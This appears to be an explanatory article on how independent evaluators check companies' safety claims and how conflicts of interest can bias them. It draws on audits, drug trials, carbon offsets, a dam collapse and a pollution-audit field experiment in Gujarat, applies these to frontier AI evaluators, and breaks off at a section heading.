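# Independent evaluation of industry safety claims and the control of conflicts of interest

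## What a safety claim is and what makes its checker independent

Independent evaluation of safety claims is the practice of having outsiders check what a company says about the safety of its products. Most of it is routine, as when laboratories test toys and kettles, accountants audit company accounts, and aviation authorities examine new aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. The practice reached artificial intelligence late, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains. In all these fields, the outsider nearly always needs something from the company, such as a fee, a copy of the product or an invitation to come back, and that need can bias the judgement others rely on.

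A safety claim is a developer's statement that its product, system or practice meets a stated level of safety under stated conditions. For example, a company that develops a small driverless shuttle bus might claim that the bus brakes for a crossing pedestrian at least 99% of the time.

### From the claim to a decision

Nobody can check that claim until the developer specifies which crossings the 99% covers and whether slowing to walking pace and then touching someone counts as braking. The figure may depend on daylight, rain, the shuttle's speed, and whether the pedestrian is an adult in the open or a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Without these details, the shuttle could satisfy the claim in a dry car park and fail it on the street. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a simpler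 example: a standard meant to ensure that a coffee pot is electrically safe is inadequate if it covers the cord but not the heating element.

Suppose the developer's evidence is 100 staged crossings in which the shuttle braked every time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a shuttle that brakes only 98% of the time would still get through 100 crossings without a miss about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). To support "at least 99%" with the conventional 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 crossings without a miss, the smallest n for which 0.99 to the power of n falls below 0.05. If there is one miss, the developer needs 473 crossings. These calculations apply only if the staged crossings resemble the ones on the street, and repeating the test cannot show that they do.

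Carnahan and Phelps, following the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, divide what follows into steps. Someone examines the product and writes up the evidence. Someone reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement. Someone then issues an attestation, a formal statement that it does. Surveillance may follow, meaning repeat checks to keep the statement valid. A shuttle would need many such checks, because one software update can change how it brakes.

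The regulator's or buyer's decision is separate from the evaluator's finding. An evaluator may find that the shuttle does brake 99% of the time in dry daylight, but the city that licenses the shuttle, or the bus company that buys it, decides whether one miss in a hundred is tolerable outside a school.

Publishing all the evidence would help people judge a safety claim for themselves, but only up to a point. The shuttle's braking software is a trade secret, and once the exact test crossings are public, the developer can tune the shuttle to them. In AI, some of the evidence is itself dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian sister institute's case for as much openness as possible, with an exception for sensitive material such as chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test data and techniques for breaking a model's safeguards. Releasing that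 material could help attackers and contaminate later tests. The evidence that is published takes expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues add that people can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, or whether someone softened or withheld the bad results.

When the material behind a safety claim is confidential, the usual solution is to let an evaluator read it and publish a conclusion. Everyone else then has to trust the evaluator.

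### Who checks, and what the check consists of

Standards bodies classify checkers by their stake in the product. A first-party check is done by the developer, as when the maker of a driverless shuttle runs the test crossings itself. A second-party check is done by a user, such as a bus company that may buy the shuttles. A third-party evaluator is independent of both the developer and the users. A transit agency that has already promised the mayor a driverless line has a stake in the result, and its engineers would not count as a third party even if they don't favor the developer.

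People also use the words for the checking itself loosely, in AI especially, so the differences are worth spelling out.

- In testing, a laboratory measures something by a set procedure. It runs 299 crossings and reports how often the shuttle braked. The test report supplies evidence for a verdict and does not include one.
- In an audit, someone compares records, practices or claims with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Did the developer log every run, including the ones it aborted? Was the software in the test vehicle the version now on the street?
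- Certification is a third party's formal statement that the product or organisation meets a standard. A developer may make the same statement about its own product, but that is a supplier's declaration. Carnahan and Phelps regard it as suitable mainly where failure does little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well.
- Accreditation sits one level up. A higher body formally recognises that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

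Developers may test and inspect their own products, but according to the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* only third parties may certify or accredit. Accreditation applies to the laboratory, not the shuttle, so "tested by an accredited laboratory" could be true of a shuttle that failed its tests.

### Three dimensions of independence

The most exact definition of independence comes from software engineering. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, publishes standard 1012 on "verification and validation", which in software means checking that a program matches its specification and does what its users need. (The current edition, IEEE (2025), also covers whole systems and hardware.) An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), defines independent checking by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial.

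Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the product, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. IEEE allows shared tools, such as simulators, where a second version would cost too much, but the checkers must first test the tool because a fault in it can hide errors in the product. For example, if the developer's simulator contains only pedestrians who walk straight across, an evaluator who borrows it will not learn what the shuttle does when somebody hesitates at the kerb, and will agree with the developer only because both used the same flawed simulator.

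Managerial independence means that the organisation responsible for the check is separate from both the product's developers and the programme's managers. The checkers choose which parts to examine, by what methods, on what schedule, and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first. A shuttle evaluator that tests a list of forty crossings chosen by the developer, then sends the draft back for sign-off, lacks managerial independence, however skilled its engineers are.

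Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget. IEEE's concern is that money for the check gets diverted to other work halfway through, or that someone uses it to apply pressure. Controlling the budget is slightly different from providing the money. An evaluator is freer when the developer pays the whole fee at the start, with no way of getting it back, than when it pays month by month.

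A checker can be independent in one respect but not in another. A safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Space Shuttle programme because it sat outside the programme and reported to the centre's director. But it was not financially independent, according to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, because part of its money for checking the software came from the programme. Under the rules in NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, an agency facility now does such checks on selected projects, with funding and management separate from the project's own.

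IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three dimensions. Here they are with the driverless shuttle filled in:

| Form | Who checks the shuttle | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically hired by the customer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate firm that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
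| Integrated | An outside organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, sitting in on the same reviews as the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form is generally required for software whose failure could kill people, such as braking software. But US Air Force representatives told the National Academies' committee that findings took longer to reach the developers when the checkers were further from the daily work. The grades are also open to argument. IEEE rates the modified form as financially rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget, but the committee stressed that the same organisation directs and funds both the checkers and the developers.

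The term "embedded" in the last row means something different in AI, where an "embedded assessment" gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. That is much closer to IEEE's integrated form than to its embedded one.

### Independence of mind, and five threats to it

An evaluator can pass every organisational and financial test of independence and still be biased. The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024), distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that someone's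 judgement was compromised.

An evaluator who owns shares in the shuttle company might still report every missed pedestrian honestly. That evaluator has independence of mind but lacks independence in appearance. Appearance matters because the public can check who owns shares but cannot check what an evaluator is thinking. Bias may also be unconscious, as IESBA recognises, in which case the evaluator's own assurance is worth little. A conflict of interest is therefore any tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out is not an accusation.

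IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats. The definitions below are the accountants', the examples come from the shuttle.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the evaluator. A laboratory wins the work with a fee so low that it can afford only 100 of the 299 crossings.
- Self-review: the evaluator relies on its own earlier work without judging it properly. An engineering firm helps design the emergency braking in spring and comes back in autumn to check it.
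- Advocacy: the evaluator promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers. The laboratory's director lobbies the city council for a driverless-shuttle ordinance on the developer's behalf, then signs the test report.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the client's work. After six years of shared test days, an inspector takes the developer's word that a missed pedestrian was a sensor glitch and that the engineers have fixed it.
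- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively. The developer hints that it will find another laboratory if the report mentions the misses at night.

One circumstance can create several threats at once, and IESBA's code requires an accountant to remove them, reduce them to an acceptable level or decline the work. One of its examples of an intimidation threat is an accountant feeling pressured to agree with a client because the client has more expertise on the matter. Evaluators of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are in a similar position most of the time, since the developer's staff built the model being evaluated.

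### The AI evaluators, and the need to be invited back

The evaluators mentioned most often are METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. METR is a nonprofit research organisation. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with its co-founder and head of research about how to tell whether AI systems have become capable enough to threaten humanity. Apollo Research, based in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people who use them. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models from inside government. The UK also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of nine countries and the European Union. In the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), members call third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

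Outside assessors do different kinds of work for developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Assessors may confirm the developer's own evaluation by repeating it or reviewing its method and reasoning, test the claim's robustness with methods they choose themselves, or add expertise and staff to the developer's team. The Forum concedes that the third kind is less about evaluating safety claims. A company can therefore truthfully announce that outside experts took part in testing even if no outsider has checked a claim.

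By May 2024, METR had posted *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to say that it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and that nobody should describe its work as an audit. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations, for three reasons. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release a model. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. For GPT-4, OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The testers never had the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which might have brought out more of its abilities.

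In the shuttle example, this would be like a laboratory driving a prototype it isn't allowed to adjust and agreeing to keep the results confidential, after which the developer launches a different vehicle. Such testing may be useful, but it has no reported conclusion and no agreed link to anyone's decision, so calling it an audit would imply an assurance about the launch that no one had given. METR added that its priority was the science of evaluation, which it could pursue without being an auditor. It was open to formal third-party work, but whether it took any on would depend partly on whether AI companies wanted it and would give it the necessary access.

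The accountants' five threats only partly cover that last condition. A listed company must have an auditor and show that auditor its books, whereas AI evaluators have mostly needed an invitation to see an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant such access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum describes much the same arrangement more mildly, from the developers' side. It says developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is likely to be meaningful.

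The Forum also observes that few organisations can do this work. Their scarcity may give them some bargaining power, but there are few frontier developers too, so an evaluator shut out by one of them loses a large part of what there is to evaluate. Refusing the developer's money does not help much, because an evaluator who takes no fee still needs access to the next model. A shuttle evaluator who falls out with the developer can still film and count from the kerb. An AI evaluator in the same position can still test whatever the public can use, but loses access to the unreleased models, the internals and the versions with the safeguards switched off. Even without a threat, this dependence can affect how strongly an evaluator words a finding, because the evaluator knows that the developer will decide who gets to study the next model.

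## Why an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer may go easy

An evaluator that wants to be hired again can go easy on a developer by failing to find a fault, or by finding it and not reporting it. The economist Linda DeAngelo covered both possibilities in accounting in 1981, when she defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field.

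The chance that an evaluator reveals a fault is the chance that it finds the fault multiplied by the chance that it reports what it finds. Suppose a city's driverless shuttle brakes too late at dusk. A skilled laboratory has a 90% chance of noticing but only a 50% chance of then reporting it, so the city hears about the fault 45% of the time. A less skilled laboratory that notices the fault 60% of the time and always reports it is the better evaluator. The city can't easily tell which one it has, because a clean report looks the same whether the shuttle is sound, the laboratory missed the fault, or the laboratory left it out.

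### When a false pass pays

Take the case where the laboratory has found the fault and is deciding what to write. Three quantities matter if it cares only about money. V is the value of keeping the client, meaning the future profit the laboratory expects to lose by reporting honestly. q is the chance that somebody later exposes the false pass. P is what exposure would cost in damages, fines and lost work. A false pass pays when

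V > q × P

If V is $200,000, q is 5% and P is $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the laboratory gains an expected $150,000 by passing a shuttle it knows to be faulty. If q rises above 20%, the expected penalty exceeds $200,000 and the laboratory does better by reporting the fault. The same is true if V falls below $50,000 or P rises above $4 million.

V is usually less than the value of the whole contract, because a developer may stay with a laboratory that gives it bad news. If the future work is worth $400,000 in profit and a bad report would lose the laboratory that work half the time, V is $200,000. V can also be something other than money, such as an AI evaluator's access to the developer's next model.

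Some evidence on q comes from accounting. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) looked at 533 cases of misstated company accounts and found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the auditor who had signed them in 93, or 17%. All 533 misstatements had already been discovered. If only 30% of misstatements are ever discovered (an assumption, since nobody can count the rest), the chance of an SEC charge is about 5%. Lawsuits and departing clients would push q higher. Kedia and colleagues decline to call 17% too low, because some of the auditors presumably didn't know about the misconduct.

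The condition assumes an evaluator without a conscience, so it can't be used to predict how many real ones give in. The choice is also usually less stark than the condition implies. A laboratory that expects trouble from a bad finding can schedule fewer runs at dusk. It then has no bad finding to hide, and misconduct will be hard to prove later, which also lowers q.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

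A developer that chooses its own evaluator may be able to get a false pass without anybody cheating. Suppose five laboratories do honest work, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a faulty shuttle. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five catch the fault is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. So a developer that tries all five has a 41% chance of at least one pass. With ten laboratories, the chance is 65%.

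The developer shows the city the one pass and doesn't mention the failures. Suppose a fifth of all shuttles are unsafe and every safe one passes. If each developer goes to one laboratory, about 2.4% of the shuttles that pass are unsafe. If the makers of unsafe shuttles try up to five laboratories, the share rises to 9.3%, even though each laboratory is as accurate as before.

It is a strong assumption that the five laboratories make errors independently. If they all use the same flawed simulator, they will tend to make the same mistake, and further opinions will add little. On the other hand, a developer that already knows which laboratory is lenient needs to go only to that one.

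Economists have modelled this problem for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default and are usually paid by the company issuing it. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the issuer sees several ratings and discloses only the best, so the disclosed rating is too high on average. The bias is small for simple assets, because their ratings nearly agree, and larger for complex assets, because their ratings vary more. Adding agencies makes it worse. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that may inflate ratings on purpose and investors who take ratings at face value. Competition can do harm in this model too, because it gives issuers more agencies to choose from.

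Safety evaluators are also more likely to disagree when the question is complex. Laboratories measuring a stopping distance on dry tarmac should get nearly the same answer, but evaluators may reasonably differ on whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. For now, the shortage of AI evaluators limits how much developers can shop around, but they can still choose the evaluator whose methods suit them.

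### Bias the evaluator does not notice

So far we have assumed that the evaluator either knows the truth or makes honest random errors. But *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives a psychological account called moral seduction, in which professionals with a conflict of interest are often unaware of how far it has compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors are more lenient towards a company that hires them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and asked whether the company's accounts complied with the rules. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor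 considering buying a stake in it. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = .037).

The effect was modest, but the auditors were under little pressure to favour the client. The client was not real, and nobody had to justify a decision. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after the Enron scandal. But when the researchers asked for the correct valuation instead of a yes or no, the lean towards the client was not statistically significant. Having the auditors form their own valuation before seeing the company's did not reduce the bias.

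Hypothetical cases can't show whether the auditors believed their own answers, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. This gave agents who had knowingly slanted their advice a reason to report what they really believed.

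They didn't manage to. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents guessed that their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the panel's. In a third experiment, again with 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, and 25% were right.

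The second experiment compared three types of pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some the hope of future business at the client's discretion. The hope of future business changed what agents told the client. Only 17% of these agents endorsed the client's valuation, compared with about half of the others, and two-thirds of the revisions they suggested pushed the figure further in the client's favour. But the type of pay made no significant difference to agents' private judgements, and those on a flat fee were biased too. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a partisan affected private judgement more than money did. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents also began as open advocates, which an evaluator is not supposed to be, so the size of the bias probably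 doesn't transfer to a test laboratory.

If the bias does transfer, raising the penalty, as the incentive condition suggests, is a weaker remedy. A higher penalty deters an evaluator who is considering lying, but it does much less to one who sees a late stop at dusk, remembers the developer's remark about a dirty sensor, and sincerely records an equipment problem. In DeAngelo's terms, financial incentives mostly affect whether an evaluator reports a problem, while unnoticed bias mostly affects whether the evaluator finds it.

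### A certified dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine burst near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed at least 270 people, many of them workers at the mine. The mining company Vale owned the dam. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable a few months earlier, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the victims. The Brazilian Report dates the certification to four months before the collapse.

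The SEC sued Vale over what it had told investors. SEC (2022) alleges that from 2016 Vale manipulated several dam safety audits and obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates, while assuring the public that 100% of its dams were certified stable. Vale paid $56 million to settle without admitting or denying the charges (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety*, 2023).

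TÜV SÜD's responsibility is still before the courts. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, reports from a civil trial in Munich where about 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million from the company. Their lawyer says that Brazilian staff had doubts about the dam and showed a German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. In Brazil, a criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026. According to ECCHR, Munich prosecutors have investigated a German manager since 2019 without bringing charges.

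People cite Brumadinho as the standard example of what goes wrong when the developer pays the evaluator, but whether payment was the main problem depends on which party's account is correct. If Vale manipulated the audits, an evaluator on a government salary might also have signed. If the certificate met the legal requirements, those requirements may have been too weak. Payment was the main problem only if engineers set their doubts aside to keep a client. Even a judgment against TÜV SÜD would explain only one certificate. Without a comparison, it would not show how often evaluators paid by somebody else would have refused to sign. The disaster does show that a large, well-known testing company can certify a dam that is about to collapse.

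### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Much more data is available in medicine, because most published trials declare who funded them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled 75 papers that had compared trials sponsored by the manufacturer with trials sponsored by others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 trials across those papers.

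Industry-sponsored trials found the product effective more often than other trials did, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other trials had favourable results, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials also reached favourable overall conclusions more often, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers were available on harms, too few to support a useful conclusion.

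The search for these papers ended in 2015, but later trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both percentages could be higher than in trials generally, because these are the most cited trials and favourable results may attract citations.

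Funding may not be the cause of sponsored trials' favourable results, because sponsors were not assigned to drugs at random. A company may pay for a large trial only once it is fairly confident in the drug, while a public funder tests drugs that are less likely to work, and then sponsored trials would do better without any bias. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they allocated patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored trials did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Cochrane nevertheless concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, through biases that the standard checklists don't detect. For instance, a sponsor could compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

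In sponsored trials, the written conclusions agreed with the trial's own results less often than in other trials (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). A better drug would improve both the results and the conclusions, so it can't easily explain a gap between them. This finding is closer to the evaluator's situation, because an evaluator also has to write conclusions from measurements already made.

Sponsoring a trial, however, is different from hiring an outside evaluator. Many of these trials are the manufacturer's own work, which standards bodies would call first-party evidence. The review is therefore good evidence that a financial interest and favourable findings go together, but weaker evidence about an outside laboratory that only checks.

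### Ninety-five carbon projects

Carbon offsets are a closer parallel. Each carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a developer claims its project, such as protecting a forest or handing out efficient cookstoves, has kept out of the air. The developer picks and pays an auditor to check the claim. A registry then issues the credits, which the developer sells. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions.

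The two researchers looked up who had audited 95 projects that earlier research or news reports had identified as seriously overstating their credits. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Of 33 Verra-approved auditors, 21 had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits, according to the researchers' replies to critics, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. The 33 were the auditors still active in December 2024, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

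Verra replied that the researchers had picked 95 projects out of 2,485 because they had failed, and had then wrongly concluded that the whole system was failing. It blamed the failure of the cookstove projects on alleged fraud by a developer. It accepted that some auditors of the rice projects had performed badly, and said it had suspended four of them. By its own count, four auditors also accounted for most of the faulty validations among the 95 projects. Verra pointed out that the party being checked normally pays in financial audits and food inspection too, and asked who else would pay if developers didn't.

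Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never called the sample representative. They wanted to know whether the bad projects traced back to a few bad auditors or to many, and they found many. That is a fair use of a sample chosen for failure, and Verra's figure doesn't contradict it, since 21 auditors can be involved even if four cause most of the harm. But the finding shows less than it seems to. If 305 audits were spread evenly across the 33 auditors, each would have about nine, so any busy firm was likely to appear on the list. Comparing auditors would require knowing how many sound projects each had approved and how many bad ones each had rejected.

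The study provides very little evidence about whether being chosen and paid by the developer caused auditors to approve projects, because every auditor in it worked under that arrangement. An auditor paid by somebody else might have approved the same projects, especially where the registry's own rules were generous. The auditors' trade association makes roughly this argument, saying that its members check whether a project follows the rules and that the registry is responsible for the integrity of the credits. Verra, the registry, isn't neutral either, since Giles and Coglianese note that its fees rise with the number of credits claimed.

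The case does have plenty of the ambiguity in which the experiments found bias. To credit a forest project, an auditor has to accept an estimate of how many trees loggers would have felled without it, which nobody can observe. Giles and Coglianese write, in a passage that REDD-Monitor quotes, that better methodologies can help but won't eliminate the subjective judgments behind the credits. If several of these judgments each slightly favour the client, the total error can be large even if no single decision looks corrupt.

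Isolating the effect of pay requires comparing evaluators who check similar sites under different arrangements, preferably assigned at random. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### When reputation keeps an evaluator strict

Many economists doubt that evaluators go easy as often as this implies. They argue that clients pay an evaluator for its credibility, and that one exposed false pass devalues everything else it has signed. DeAngelo herself made this argument about large audit firms, which have more clients to lose.

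Suppose V is still $200,000, q is 5% and the direct penalty is $1 million, but exposure also drives away half of the laboratory's other clients, each worth $200,000. A laboratory with 50 clients then stands to lose another $4.9 million. Its expected penalty is 5% of $5.9 million, or $295,000, which exceeds V, so honesty is more profitable. A laboratory with four clients stands to lose only another $300,000, which makes its expected penalty $65,000, so the false pass is still more profitable. Evaluators of frontier AI look more like the second laboratory because they have only a handful of possible clients.

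Accounting offers evidence for the argument. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with the clients that mattered most to them. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, the auditor's warning that the company may not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals (accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better). The paper attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations. The findings fit the condition well enough. A large client raises V, but it also raises q and P, because its collapse would make the news and bring lawsuits.

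*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent defence. The US audit regulator had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, and senators had called such rates atrocious. Doxey and colleagues reply that the audit opinions themselves are extraordinarily accurate. They estimate that the market value lost around disclosures of material restatements is about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year.

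These numbers are some evidence against the claim that developer-pays checking is worthless, but weaker evidence that auditors are strict. If 3% of companies had materially wrong accounts, an auditor who approved everything unread would be right 97% of the time. Accounts with undiscovered misstatements also count as correct. However, most accounts may be right partly because managers know they will be audited, and a count of errors doesn't measure that effect.

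Whoever picks the auditor has to want accuracy, too. In large US companies, an audit committee of the board chooses the auditor, and Doxey and colleagues find that its members value accurate opinions highly. In an essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that clients prefer auditors who do better in the regulator's inspections. Strictness therefore helps auditors attract clients, at least where inspection results are available and clients consider them. The buyer of a carbon credit has less reason to care about accuracy, since a cheap certified credit can be used for a climate pledge whether or not the trees were ever in danger.

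An evaluator's reputation also suffers only if faults come to light and people trace them back to the evaluator. An inflated carbon credit may never be discovered, and dam collapses, though obvious, are rare. If a falsely certified dam had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year and bringing a €600 million claim, that claim would add only €60,000 to the year's expected penalty, and less if the evaluator could not pay it in full. Similarly, in Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings in booms, because more investors are trusting and fewer bonds fail.

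## Changing who appoints and pays the evaluator

If someone other than the developer picks and pays the evaluator, the evaluator should be less tempted to give a false pass, because it no longer risks losing its next job over an unfavorable report. A two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this with auditors and factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator strike off auditors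 who filed false reports. Most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they submitted.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Working with the regulator, they randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

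- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Fixed pay from a central pool. The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, from money raised for the study.
- Back-checks. Staff from independent engineering colleges came unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
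- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let them check how honest that system was by comparing an auditor's reading with a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same outlet.

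The ordinary audits greatly underreported pollution. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors apparently wrote down figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings met the standard, and auditors falsely reported a further 29% as meeting it.

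Under the new system, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false passes remained, since 39% of the particle readings still lay just under the limit, against 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory was in the new system, so the improvement can't be due simply to better auditors signing up. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately but had chosen not to always do so.

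About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions directly. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the factories with the new audits. Most of the difference was in water pollutants, which were 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollutants showed no clear change. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste takes out of the water, was about 200 milligrams per litre at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment. A drop of 0.30 standard deviations would then be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. However, the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

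The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations, since accurate audits changed what factories did only where a bad reading had consequences. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit.

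### What the bundle leaves open

Every factory in the new system got all the parts, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, a factory could still shop for a lenient auditor, even if the auditor were paid from a pool. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, skip the measurements and take a bribe. An auditor assigned at random but paid 15,000 rupees couldn't afford to do the work.

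The experiment offers weak evidence about the effects of individual reforms. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed that January could have contributed. Auditors in the ordinary system also reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their factories, which suggests that back-checks have some effect without the other reforms. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central pool, the part that people most often want to copy.

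Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the gains could fade, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

According to J-PAL, the research network that Esther Duflo co-founded, the Gujarat regulator issued new statewide audit rules in 2015 that included random assignment. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for it. Both sets of rules show that governments find random assignment practical. But if a regulator adopts it without the back-checks or the adequate fee, the experiment's results are of little use for predicting what will happen.

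### Levies and pools

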